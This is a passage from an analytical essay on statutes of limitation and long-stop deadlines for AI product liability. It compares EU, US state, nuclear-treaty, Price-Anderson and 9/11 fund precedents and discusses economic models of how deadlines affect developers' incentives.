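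Judges also speak of repose, meaning freedom from the fear of old lawsuits and from the cost of preparing for them. Within a company, only people such as managers and engineers can feel that relief. Ochoa and Wistrich suspect that long periods weigh most on careless people with a conscience, since the worst wrongdoers worry least. If they are right, having no final deadline would trouble an engineer who chose a bad safety setting in 2027 more than an executive who hid the test results.

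Old claims can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the original decision. Ochoa and Wistrich imagine a drug whose side effects come to light after twenty years and bankrupt its maker. By then thousands of people may have bought shares in the company, and hundreds may have taken jobs there. If claims over a 2027 model bankrupted a leading AI developer in 2050, hospitals and power companies that depended on its current models could suffer too. But the victims' families had no part in the decision either, and shareholders can protect themselves by spreading their money across several companies.

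The argument about changing standards applies well to AI because methods of testing models change so quickly that a careful safety report from 2027 may look reckless in 2045. Judges and juries find it very hard to set aside what they now know, so a late trial tends to judge old conduct by current standards. A standard that nobody had thought of in 2027 could not have made a developer more careful then.

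Much of the law already guards against this. Under the EU directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one came later. The directive also provides a defence for undiscoverable flaws, and the Vermont, Maryland and Illinois bills include a test of the developer's knowledge. The problem would hardly arise under the ARCH Act, where care is no defence. Supporters of a long-stop can answer that such defences only require a jury to ignore certain things, whereas a long-stop usually keeps the case from reaching one.

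Courts often add that time limits make people pursue their claims promptly. That reason supports an ordinary limitation period but not a long-stop, since a deadline cannot hurry people who do not know they have a claim. A long-stop rests on a legislature's judgment that a defendant should be free of liability after a set time, according to Justia's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), a summary of the Supreme Court's decision on the contaminated wells in Asheville. The MGKF Litigation Blog describes the aim as giving the defendant a "fresh start".

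The drawback is that a long-stop can end a claim before anyone could bring it, as it did in Asheville. Ochoa and Wistrich cite an estimate that in about a tenth of reported product liability cases, more than ten years had passed between the sale and the injury. A ten-year long-stop without exceptions would have barred all of those claims. Supporters reply that victims can often still sue for negligence. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran predicts in its guide *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* (2026) that the EU long-stop will typically not end a whole case in Ireland, because claimants there usually allege fault as well. This reply doesn't work in a state like Texas, where the long-stop also covers negligence claims about a product.

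The case for a final deadline is weakest when the company knew of the danger and the victim did not. Ochoa and Wistrich doubt that society has any interest in protecting a wrongdoer who stays silent until the time runs out. A supporter of final deadlines could agree and still want them for all other defendants.

### Planning against a date

Without a final deadline, a developer and its insurers, lenders and potential buyers have to guess how long a model could lead to lawsuits. If a developer releases a model in 2027 under a ten-year long-stop, its finance department can set money aside for claims and free up whatever is left in 2037. Its insurer can price ten years of risk. A bank considering a loan, or a company considering a takeover, can list the models that could still lead to a lawsuit and ignore the rest. The developer also knows when it can delete test results and logs, and how long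 to keep a working copy of the model and the hardware that runs it.

With a ten-year final deadline, a developer can estimate the cost of a flaw in industrial equipment over that period. Without a final deadline, the cost depends on how long customers keep the equipment running, which the developer may neither know nor control. Ochoa and Wistrich write that insurers charge heavily to cover such long periods, partly because they cannot predict the number of claims or the effect of inflation. Some firms then go without insurance, which can leave their victims with less compensation.

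One argument for a fixed deadline is that it helps managers keep attention on safety. A safety team competes for staff with teams whose work has a launch date. If the company can be sued over a model until 2037, the safety team can ask for a ten-year budget to monitor it, tell customers when support will end and plan its retirement. Without a final deadline, nobody can say when the work will be finished, and work that can always wait until next year tends to lose that competition.

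Insurers can price some risks that have no fixed end. They can sell annuities, which pay an income until the buyer dies, because they have good records of how long people live. Nobody has such records for disasters caused by AI, so a fixed final deadline helps mainly by limiting the number of years an insurer has to guess about.

Ochoa and Wistrich think time limits probably affect the price of insurance, but much less than the rules on who is liable for what, and they quote a court that called the likely savings "more fanciful than real". They point out that a company can settle a known claim early or ask a court to rule on it, but neither option helps with a disaster that has not happened yet. A company remains exposed to claims until the deadline has passed for every possible claimant. A developer that sells across Europe could still face fault claims in Germany and the Netherlands long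 after its ten years of strict liability had ended.

Ten years may also be longer than any plan an AI developer makes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. It released its first GPT model in June 2018, so a ten-year long-stop would not yet have expired for any model in the series. A developer that replaces its products every year or two gains little from knowing that its liability for one of them ends in 2037 rather than 2057.

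Supporters can reply that lenders and insurers look further ahead than developers do, but lenders do not seem to insist on a final date. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold 100-year bonds, although its home state of California has no general final deadline for product liability claims.

Short product lives also weaken the case against a deadline. If nearly everyone stops using a model within three years, it will cause few sudden deaths after ten years, and a ten-year long-stop will bar few claims. The main exceptions would be slow illnesses and models that stay in use for decades.

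### When liability ends and when precautions are due

The argument about managers depends on confusing a long-stop with a safety deadline. A long-stop sets the day liability ends, whereas a safety deadline sets the day by which a developer must have tested a model, reported an incident or repaired a flaw. Managers can schedule work against a safety deadline, but a long-stop gives them no reason to finish a repair by the day it expires. In the ninth year of a ten-year long-stop, a manager who knows of a flaw that is expensive to repair may even have a reason to wait.

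Lawmakers can set safety deadlines regardless of what they decide about lawsuits. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois SB 3444 would protect a developer only if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The rival bill, SB 3261, would set up a reporting system for incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, Fortune (2026) reported.

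European law also separates the dates. The Council of the EU (2024) and the European Parliament wrote in the preamble to the product liability directive that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, even though a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a missing security update. Other laws create that duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, will require makers of connected products to deal with security flaws for a support period of normally at least five years.

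Supporters of a long-stop can reply that regulators set dates only for the precautions they have thought of. Liability covers other precautions, and there the developer must decide what to look for and how long to keep looking. A long-stop at least sets a limit on how long.

Supporters of a fixed deadline can also argue that a developer's duty may last longer than its ability to act on it. A company that published its model's weights in 2027 cannot recall them in 2045, so a judgment against it then would not make those copies any safer. Critics answer that the most important precautions come before release, and that the prospect of a lawsuit in 2045 could affect the company's decision whether to publish.

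### Suing while the product can still be corrected

A deadline can make people sue sooner, and an early suit may protect others. A company that pays for a wrong quickly has less time to repeat it. Ochoa and Wistrich argue that a late judgment will not improve a company's conduct if it stopped the practice long ago. If a family sues in 2028 over a flaw in a hospital's diagnostic model, the suit may force a correction while thousands of patients still depend on the model. If the family waits until 2045, it may still win compensation, but the hospital will probably have replaced the model.

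A fixed deadline may do less to encourage prompt filing than it seems. Wistrich, in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Statutes of Limitation*, compares the value of a claim to a long plateau that ends in a cliff, because the claimant loses nothing by waiting until the last day and loses everything by filing a day later. Wistrich would instead have the value of a late claim shrink gradually as the delay grows. This would be less harsh than a sudden cutoff, and the legislature could start the reduction early enough to reward people who sue promptly.

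A ten-year long-stop puts little pressure on people to sue in the second year. The ordinary limitation period of two or three years creates that pressure, with or without a long-stop. As a long-stop nears its end, it can even cause people to sue too early, because those who fear a future illness may file before they have any injury to prove.

Companies sometimes correct a product without being sued. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how Amazon's Alexa suggested in December 2021 that a child plug a charger halfway into a socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. After news organisations reported this, Amazon quickly issued an update to block similar answers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often act that fast once it hears of a danger. Lawsuits matter more when the company denies the problem, since a court can order it to hand over its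 records.

### The EU's exchange of strict liability for a time limit

The EU's main justification applies only to strict liability. In effect, the manufacturer pays even when it did nothing wrong, and in return its liability ends on a known date. According to Linklaters, a law firm that welcomed the judgment, the Court of Justice upheld the ten-year long-stop in LF's vaccine case on the reasoning that strict liability burdens manufacturers more than traditional liability does, and that the law must limit this burden to avoid hindering technological development. McCann FitzGerald adds that the judges accepted legal certainty and insurability as aims of the time limit.

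The long-stop is now a more important part of that exchange. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million European currency units. The new directive forbids such caps. A developer whose defective model killed thousands of people in the EU would owe whatever the courts awarded, and the long-stop is one of the few remaining limits on its liability.

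The exchange is fair to victims only if they have a real chance to sue. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that they do, because suing within ten years stops the long-stop period from running, even if the illness is still developing. The directive also lets national law allow victims to seek further compensation if their illness gets worse. Linklaters notes that a claimant could at first ask only for a declaration, a possibility Germany raised in the case.

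This helps people who are already ill but not the families of people who die suddenly after the tenth year, though the judges were not considering such a case. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the judges distinguished progressive illnesses from harm that may remain unknowable for many years.

The ARCH Act would burden developers more heavily than the EU directive does, so the EU's reasoning could also support adding a final deadline to the act. The Future of Life Institute would probably reply that developers should bear this burden. Its bill includes findings that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from the most capable models and that the few companies creating that risk profit from the activity. The EU's reasoning does not support a final deadline for claims about carelessness, where the manufacturer pays only if it did something wrong.

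### Innovation, small firms and open-weight projects

When developers and their supporters argue that liability hinders innovation, they usually mean liability in general and rarely mention time limits. In *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* (2025), the law firm Freshfields says it warned the Law Commission against "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms", which it thought would make the UK less attractive for investment and innovation. A longer final deadline, or long-stop, for latent harm was only one of the changes under review.

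Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, included a similar warning in a draft federal statute. He thought a patchwork of state rules on how developers design and release models would chill innovation, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". But he wanted to preserve the states' general laws, including the common law that negligence suits are based on, so his warning was not about old lawsuits.

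Supporters of a fixed final deadline argue that without one, a company deciding whether to release a model must weigh a few years of income against liability that never ends. A very large company may be able to bear that liability. A startup needs investors, who will ask about claims that could arrive in 2050, and it may not be able to afford decades of record-keeping. If its founders want to sell the company, the buyer may refuse to take on its old models. Congress accepted a version of this argument in 1994, when it set an eighteen-year final deadline for claims against makers of small aircraft.

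Liability that never ended may be hardest on projects that publish their model weights. Many earn little or nothing from a model that they can no longer control. They might decide to publish nothing, and users would then depend on a handful of large companies.

Lawmakers can offer certainty without a fixed final deadline. The AI LEAD Act's findings, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, state that unpredictable liability harms whole industries, and small businesses in particular. The bill's sponsors also wanted to give developers the certainty to keep innovating, but they included no final deadline. They evidently expected that certainty to come from clear rules on who is liable.

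California's record also counts against the argument, but only weakly. Many leading AI developers grew there without a general long-stop for products, but they had little strict liability to fear because, as Haykel explains, American courts have typically treated software as a service outside the usual product liability rules.

Lawmakers can also protect small firms without a time limit. Besides its threshold for training runs, the ARCH Act exempts universities, independent suppliers of tools and data, and most businesses that merely use a model. The Institute for Law & AI has suggested that rules on stolen model weights could include a safe harbour, or impose strict liability only on the largest developers. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree not to recover the cost of claims from that company. Victims can still sue both.

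A small firm may also have little reason to fear a lawsuit in 2050. It may have closed long before then, and if it has few assets, it will be judgment-proof. Open-ended liability would cost its owners most when they tried to sell the company or raise money.

Other critics object to special treatment for open models. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that developers use talk of "innovation" and "democratization" to seek exemptions from regulation, and that their open models have not genuinely disrupted the dominant companies. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces the idea of an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. Choi thinks the liability rule should not depend on whether a model is open.

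Under the Future of Life Institute's five-year cut-off for published weights, a company worried about a dangerous model could have a reason to publish its weights, because the company's liability would probably end sooner. The Institute for Law & AI has similarly warned that if developers faced penalties for letting thieves take model weights, they could avoid the penalties by giving the weights away.

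Supporters of open models can reply that without some cut-off, a careful company would never publish weights. Independent researchers would then lose models they can study in detail, including for safety flaws.

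## The case for long but finite periods, and the nuclear precedent

A ten-year long-stop gives most accident victims enough time to sue but leaves almost none for people with slow-developing cancers. A middle position keeps a final deadline but bases it on how long the harm takes to appear and how long investigators then need to trace it. The EU does this for latent injuries, with a 25-year limit. Nuclear law does it more widely, because its drafters had to plan for accidents that could go on killing people for decades.

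### Tools for setting a final date

The simplest option is a longer long-stop for death and injury claims than for property claims. If an AI agent wrecks a factory's machines, the owner knows of the loss that day and can usually afford an investigation. A worker who breathed in fumes from the same accident may feel well for fifteen years. Ending property claims after ten years also means the developer and its insurer no longer have to hold money in reserve for them.

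Lawmakers can also exempt slow-developing illnesses from a short long-stop. In 1995 the US House of Representatives passed a product liability bill with a fifteen-year long-stop that did not cover illnesses whose evidence "does not ordinarily appear" within fifteen years of first exposure. A court could apply that test using medical research on how long the disease usually takes to appear, without deciding when a particular patient fell ill. The Senate's version set twenty years for business equipment and exempted toxic harm, according to a legal memo in the Congressional Record (1995). President Clinton vetoed the final bill in 1996.

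A third tool restarts the long-stop when the developer makes a substantial update. The 1994 US law that protects makers of small aircraft has a careful version of this rule. Its eighteen years run from the aircraft's first delivery, but a replacement part gets its own eighteen years, and only for accidents that the part causes. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and adds the ability to operate valves in 2035. Under a similar rule, claims over harm from the new ability would have a fresh period, while claims over the model's original flaws would still expire on the original date. The rule works for aircraft because an investigator can examine the failed part. With a retrained model, a court would have to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and see whether both failed, which it could do only if the developer had kept working copies of each.

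The same aircraft law withdraws protection from a manufacturer that knowingly hid required safety information from the aviation regulator, if that information concerned the cause of the accident. But the claimant must set out the facts of the concealment in detail when filing suit, usually before seeing any company records. An AI law could make this easier by relying on reporting duties. If a developer had to report an incident within 15 days and did not, the long-stop could pause from the day the report was due until the developer filed it. A family would have to prove only that the report was missing, not what managers intended. The pause would not help when nobody at the company had noticed the danger.

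Congress also exempted people outside the aircraft from the eighteen-year limit, so a family whose house is hit by a thirty-year-old plane can still sue the manufacturer. A similar AI rule could keep the long-stop for customers, who chose the product and could have asked about its age, and drop it for bystanders. The exception would matter a great deal in an AI disaster, because most of the people killed by a gas leak or an engineered epidemic would be bystanders.

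### From ten years to thirty in the nuclear treaties

The first nuclear treaties ended claims ten years after the accident, when the usual limit for injury claims in many countries was thirty years. These treaties were the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly western European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide. *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a commentary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the drafters' reasons. They did not want operators and insurers to set money aside for decades against claims that might never come. They knew it would be hard to prove that an illness that appeared late came from a particular accident. They also thought a longer period might hurt victims, because courts could delay payments for known injuries in case later claims changed the total.

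The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 weakened the case for a ten-year limit. Fallout crossed many borders, and the Soviet Union, which belonged to neither treaty, denied that it owed anyone compensation. When governments reopened the treaties, the IAEA recounts, one demand was for a limit long enough to cover the illnesses that radiation can cause years later. The Vienna Convention's 1997 protocol and the Paris Convention's 2004 protocol both extended the limit to thirty years for death and personal injury, as *Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2006) notes. The limit for other kinds of damage stayed at ten years. Unlike claimants who rely on the EU's 25-year rule, people injured in a nuclear accident don't have to show that their injury was latent to get the thirty years.

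Governments were slow to accept the change. The 1997 protocol took effect in 2003 and has 17 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability*. The 2004 protocol took effect only in January 2022, partly because private insurers were reluctant to cover injuries over such a long period. Another 1997 nuclear treaty, whose members include the United States and Japan, kept a basic limit of ten years.

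The nuclear periods run from the accident, whereas most product long-stops run from the sale or release. If a reactor fails after forty years of operation, its victims still get the full period. Applied to AI, this rule would prevent claims from expiring before anyone had died. In the chemical-plant example, the leak happened in 2031, so the final date would be 2061. The families would still have to meet any shorter limit that runs from when they learned the cause, which can be as short as three years under the Vienna Convention.

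A developer could object that this leaves it open to claims for as long as anyone uses its model. Nuclear operators accept that, but they can shut a reactor down. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise withdraw it, and then faces claims only for past accidents. A developer that has published the weights cannot. The original Vienna Convention dealt with a similar problem, radioactive material that had been stolen, lost or abandoned, by giving victims ten years from the accident but never more than twenty from the theft, loss or abandonment. A legislature could set a similar outer limit for published weights, counted from publication, and could make it much longer than the five years in the ARCH Act.

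### How the treaties pay for the longer period

Thirty years of liability does little for a victim if the responsible company no longer exists when the claim is made. The nuclear treaties deal with this by making one company liable and requiring it to have money for claims. Victims can sue only the operator of the plant, so they never have to work out whether the builder or the fuel supplier was at fault. The operator is strictly liable and must carry insurance or other financial security. If the insurance falls short, the state where the plant stands must pay the difference, up to the legal limit on the operator's liability.

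The original Vienna Convention let a country accept claims more than ten years after a nuclear accident only if insurance or public money covered the operator for the extra time. A legislature that followed this rule for AI would have to secure funding for thirty years before giving families that long to sue.

Exclusive liability would also help AI claimants by shortening the time they need to sue. In the chemical-plant example, investigators spent years deciding whether the company that trained the model or the one that adapted it was to blame. If the law made one of them liable in advance, the families could sue as soon as they knew the control system had failed.

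But exclusivity also makes the final date harsher. A German family whose strict product claim has expired can still sue for carelessness for up to thirty years after the careless act. The nuclear treaties rule out that second claim, because the operator is liable only under them and nobody else is liable.

Late claimants face a further risk when total compensation is capped. The 1997 protocol requires countries to make available at least 300 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several major currencies), or about $411 million in 2020. That would cover only 41 deaths at $10 million each, though countries may set a higher limit or none. Suits filed more than ten years after the accident cannot reduce what earlier claimants receive, so a person whose cancer appears in year 25 may have a valid claim but no money left to collect.

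### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States uses a different system, which once set a final deadline for claims from the worst accidents but no longer does. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee money for victims and because it feared that insurance costs would stop companies from building reactors, according to *Senate Report 108-218*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes three layers of cover: insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. For commercial reactors, the government's backing is a commitment that Congress will consider what further help victims need.

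The original Price-Anderson Act left time limits to the states, and some state limits could expire before a radiation injury appeared. In 1966, in *Pub. Law 89-645*, Congress let officials require operators and their insurers to waive state limits for claimants who sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause, and within ten years of the accident. Congress raised the ten years to twenty in 1975 and removed the outer limit in 1988. The 1966 law also directed courts dividing limited funds to reserve money for injuries discovered later, which partly solves the problem of early claimants emptying the fund.

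This generous rule applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and regulators decide which accidents qualify. They decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did not. Some people who blamed it for their injuries sued in Mississippi, where the general time limit was then six years. In *In re TMI* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the 1988 amendments required it to apply Pennsylvania's two-year limit retroactively, which ended the claims of 42 people. An AI law that relaxed its deadlines only for officially declared catastrophes could bar families' claims in the same way.

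Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act several times, most recently to the end of 2065, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). That date is the deadline for the government to enter new agreements to cover operators, not for victims to file claims.

### Trout's proposal for AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) is the most developed attempt to adapt this system to AI. It proposes that developers of the most advanced models be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Because the definition includes near misses, it would probably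 cover an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

Developers' liability would have a cap, and they would have to buy insurance up to that amount. Trout thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful. Insurance would turn a remote and uncertain loss into an annual premium. Trout expects insurers to do much of a regulator's work, since they would have to inspect developers and model the risks to set premiums, as nuclear insurers do.

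*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for disasters too large for any insurer. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on estimates of risk from a regular survey of experts. The fees would fall as the estimated risk fell. Nuclear operators' fees, by contrast, depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave an operator no reason to take more care once it had built the plant.

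Neither paper proposes a time limit for victims to sue. One sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is "within time frame t", but the answer only helps to set the fee. Trout wants the government scheme to have an expiry date, so that lawmakers review it and private companies take on more of the risk over time. That date, like Price-Anderson's, would apply to the scheme and not to claims.

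The omission matters more for Trout's plan than it would for an ordinary liability law. Exclusive liability would presumably end negligence suits against other companies over the same disaster, so families would depend on a single claim. If a legislature adopted the plan without a time limit, existing limits might apply, such as the Texas limit of two years from the death. The legislature would also have to decide how long each policy must cover claims, because a policy that covers only claims made during the year of the premium would not help someone who fell ill twenty years later.

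Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, for catastrophic risks only. A permanent insurer of this kind could hold reserves for longer than a company that sells cover year by year, and would have a reason to keep old safety records. Trout's own reason for recommending it is that it would have the strongest incentive to reduce risk.

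The plan fits open-weight models badly because a nuclear operator controls one licensed site, while a developer with exclusive liability for published weights would be liable for harm caused by every firm that altered them. Kierans and colleagues would put part of that liability on developers. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to be similarly responsible for misuse.

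### Compensation funds

A government can also pay victims from a fund without changing the time limit on lawsuits. Haykel calls such schemes the "net", as opposed to the "stick" of liability, because they pay quickly and without a finding of fault. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund shows how long such a scheme may have to last.

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund within weeks of the 2001 attacks and capped the airlines' liability at the amount of their insurance. Applicants to the fund generally had to give up the right to sue. The fund closed in 2004, after paying 2,680 people injured in the attacks or the rescue and the families of 2,880 people who had died, according to ABC Color's *Fondo de Víctimas de 11-S paga 18.560 millones de dólares* (2026). Thousands of people who had breathed in the dust then fell ill, and Congress reopened the fund in 2011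 with a new closing date and a limited budget. It extended the date in 2015. In 2019 the money ran short, and the administrator cut pending awards by half and later ones by 70%. Congress restored the awards that July and extended the fund to October 2090.

The fund's final date is 89 years after the attacks, when the youngest people exposed to the dust will be about 90. Applicants must also register within two years of an official finding that their illness is related to the attacks. This combination of a short period from discovery and a very distant final date is roughly what supporters of long but finite periods want for lawsuits.

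A ten-year limit would have shut out most of the death claims made to the fund. It had received 610 by the end of 2015 and 10,029 by October 2026, more than three times the number killed on the day, Castro (2026) reported in *9/11 death claims pass 10,000 as cancer toll keeps rising*. These are claims, not confirmed deaths from the dust. Of the 6,397 death awards approved so far, 5,997 involved cancer, according to figures from a lawyer who represents claimants. The fund still receives over 800 applications a month, 200 more than in 2023, its administrator said in WXXI News' *25 years after 9/11, survivors face emerging health risks* (2026).

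The fund checks whether an applicant was in the exposure zone during a set period and has a condition on an official list, so applicants do not each have to prove that the dust caused their illness. The federal health programme that certifies the illnesses also applies minimum latencies of eleven years for mesothelioma and four for most solid tumours, and it does not normally certify a cancer that appears sooner.

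Taxpayers finance the September 11th fund, so it puts no pressure on anyone to prevent the next disaster. An AI fund could instead charge developers, perhaps through a fee on training runs like the one Trout proposes. But Trout would spend that revenue on public programmes such as safety research, so victims in year thirty would depend on the government's willingness to pay. The September 11th fund needed Congress to act three times after 2004, even though its claimants were unusually sympathetic. Victims of a less publicised disaster, such as a water-treatment error, might not get the same attention.

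### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Lawmakers could choose thirty years for nuclear injuries because scientists knew a good deal about radiation. Instruments can measure a dose, and studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki show roughly when different cancers appear. The United States uses such data to decide cancer claims from people who made nuclear weapons. Officials estimate a worker's dose and pay if radiation was at least as likely as not to have caused the cancer, giving the worker the benefit of the doubt.

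AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose. If a model misjudges a drug, the patient's illness appears after that drug's latency period, which a legislature could take from medical research. But the patient must then prove that the model's error, and not some other failure, let the drug through. For a person harmed by a chatbot over several years, there is no latency figure to use, because nobody knows how many conversations cause what injury or how long afterwards. In a sudden disaster the deaths are obvious, and the delay comes entirely from finding the cause.

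Measurement failed after September 11th as well, so the comparison is less one-sided than it seems. Officials did not sample the air early enough, and a doctor at the health programme told WXXI News how hard it had been to reconstruct "who was exposed to what, at what level, and for how long". The fund got around this by using a person's location in place of a dose. An AI law could do something similar if regulators kept a register of which hospitals, factories and water plants used which model, and when. A patient could then show that she had been treated at a listed hospital while it was using a faulty model.

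Lawmakers can shorten the search for a cause, even though they cannot make a cancer appear sooner. A software system can record its inputs and actions in more detail than any asbestos factory could. If developers and their customers had to keep those records for as long as victims could sue, investigators might need months instead of years. Without such a duty, families could have a long time to sue but find that the evidence no longer existed.

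### Why 25 years?

Lunt and Samuel, the British claimants' lawyers who want the 25-year long-stop, argue that ten years is too short because injuries from medical products can take longer to come to light. An implant may sit on a hospital shelf for years after the ten-year period starts, then work for several more before it fails. Doctors may mistake the first symptoms for something else. Britain has no full register for most medical products, so a pattern of failures can go unnoticed. The extension would cover only people with latent injuries who could not reasonably have sued within ten years.

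Lunt and Samuel also answer the objection that old claims are unfair to manufacturers. They argue that digital records make batches easier to trace, that regulators already require companies to keep many documents, and that British courts have long handled diseases that take decades to appear. They add that manufacturers who sell in the EU must prepare for 25 years anyway, so the same period in Britain would cost them little more. These are good reasons for a period longer than 10 years, but only the last supports 25 in particular, and only if the EU chose well. The EU's figure was a political compromise between the European Commission, which had proposed 15 years for latent injuries, and the European Parliament, which had asked for 30.

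A better justification for the length of the period would add up the years between a model's release and the exposure or accident, the years before the harm appears, and the years victims need to trace the cause and sue. The table does this for four cases, using assumed figures. In the two drug cases, a developer releases a model in 2027, and the drug that the model misjudged reaches patients in 2035.

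| Case | Release to exposure or accident | Until harm appears | To trace the cause and sue | Total from release | Total from exposure or accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-plant leak | 4 years | 0 | 10 years | 14 years | 10 years |
| Drug that causes a tumour after ten years | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years | 23 years | 15 years |
| Drug that causes a tumour after twenty years | 8 years | 20 years | 5 years | 33 years | 25 years |
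| Hidden flaw in industrial equipment that first kills in year twenty | 20 years | 0 | 10 years | 30 years | 10 years |

If the long-stop runs from release, fifteen years is enough only for the leak, 25 years is enough only for the first two cases, and forty years is enough for all four. If it runs from the exposure or accident, 25 years is just enough for all four. On these figures, moving the start date from release to the exposure or accident helps victims as much as extending the limit from 25 to forty years, and it does not keep claims open for forty years over models that nobody still uses. Some diseases would still appear after the 25 years had ended. Marcel Jann, the Swiss asbestos victim, learned of his cancer 32 years after his exposure ended.

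Supporters of a fifteen-year limit would have to show that few AI harms take long to appear or that investigators usually find the cause quickly, while supporters of forty years would have to show that many valid claims arrive after year 25 and that enough evidence and money survive to decide and pay them. Nobody has the data for either. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one that American aviation uses for safety reports. The database is meant to help insurers set prices, but it could also record how long each harm took to appear and to investigate. Congress has renewed the Price-Anderson Act every decade or two since 1957, and lawmakers could similarly set a provisional time limit for AI claims and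 revise it once they had such records.

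## Does a longer liability window make developers more careful?

A company that releases an AI model in 2027 will consider the risk of a lawsuit in 2045 only if that risk already costs it something in 2027. Economists have modelled the size of that cost, and a few have searched accident records for signs that it changes how companies and their customers behave.

### The trade-off in economic models

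In the usual economic model of accidents, a company spends money on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. A time limit weakens this incentive because some victims sue too late. *Statutes of limitations for accident cases* (Baker and Miceli, 2000) treats the delay before a victim sues as random, so the share of possible suits that arrive in time approaches 100% as the limit gets longer. If a fifth of bereaved families would sue too late, a company that owes $10 million per death has the same incentive as if it owed $8 million and every family sued in time.

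Baker and Miceli find no reason for a finite limit in their basic model, where courts never make mistakes. They do find one when they allow for error, because stale evidence makes courts more likely to get a case wrong, and mistaken cases cost money to fight. The best limit is then the length at which another year would add as much in wasteful litigation costs as it would save in accident costs. Miceli (2000), in *Deterrence, litigation costs, and the statute of limitations for tort suits*, also weighs deterrence against the cost of going to court. In a model like this, the best length depends on how quickly evidence decays. If AI developers had to keep logs and a working copy of each model, courts would make fewer mistakes about old claims, and the case for a longer limit would be stronger.

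Baker and Miceli tested their model on the limits that 47 states had in 1916, using census data from 1910. The model explained the differences between states reasonably well, though better for property damage than for personal injury. But they tested whether legislatures had behaved as if they were making this trade-off, so their results could not show whether longer limits had prevented any accidents.

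Danzon (1984), in *Tort Reform and the Role of Government in Private Insurance Markets*, argues that the gains from a long window shrink as the years pass, partly because a company cannot follow a legal standard that courts have not yet set. Danzon therefore thought that long-stops should be shorter where the law is more volatile, and that a period long enough to cover cancers would probably cost more than it was worth. Few areas of law are as unsettled as AI liability, so on this view AI should have a short long-stop. The argument is weaker when the developer recognised the danger at the time, because it could know to fix the flaw without predicting the law.

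### What a final date is worth in money

Companies value a dollar they must pay later at less than a dollar they must pay now. Suppose a model has the same chance h of causing a disaster every year, each disaster costs its developer D, and the developer discounts future costs at a yearly rate r. With no final date for claims, the expected liability is worth hD/r today. With a final date, or long-stop, after T years, it is worth (hD/r) × (1 − e^(−rT)), where e is about 2.718. The long-stop removes a share e^(−rT) of the expected liability.

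If the risk from a model stays constant, a ten-year long-stop removes 37% of the present value of expected liability at a discount rate of 10%, and a 25-year one removes 8%. At 5%, the shares are 61% and 29%. But risk usually falls as people stop using a model, so the share removed can be much smaller. If use halves every k years and risk falls in proportion, the share is e^(−(r + 0.69/k)T), where r is the discount rate and T is the length of the long-stop in years.

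| Long-stop, counted from release | Constant risk, 5% discount rate | Constant risk, 10% discount rate | Use halves every ten years, 10% discount rate | Use halves every two years, 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 78% | 61% | 43% | 11% |
| 10 years | 61% | 37% | 18% | 1% |
| 25 years | 29% | 8% | 1% | Less than 0.01% |

Discounting weakens the earlier example of the flaw in industrial equipment, which would cost $600 million to fix and carried an expected liability of $40 million a year for thirty years. At 5%, thirty years of liability is worth $621 million today, so the repair barely pays for itself. A ten-year long-stop cuts the figure to $315 million, and the developer leaves the flaw alone. At 10%, even thirty years of liability is worth only $380 million, so the developer would not fix the flaw with or without a long-stop. At that rate, the long-stop would affect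 only repairs that cost between $253 million and $380 million.

Rising awards counteract discounting. If damages grow by 5% a year, the 5% column applies to a developer that discounts at 10%. Danzon cites an insurance industry estimate that the average cost of a product injury claim grew by 19.4% a year from 1971 to 1978, a period of high inflation. When awards grow faster than the discount rate, later years of liability weigh more than earlier ones.

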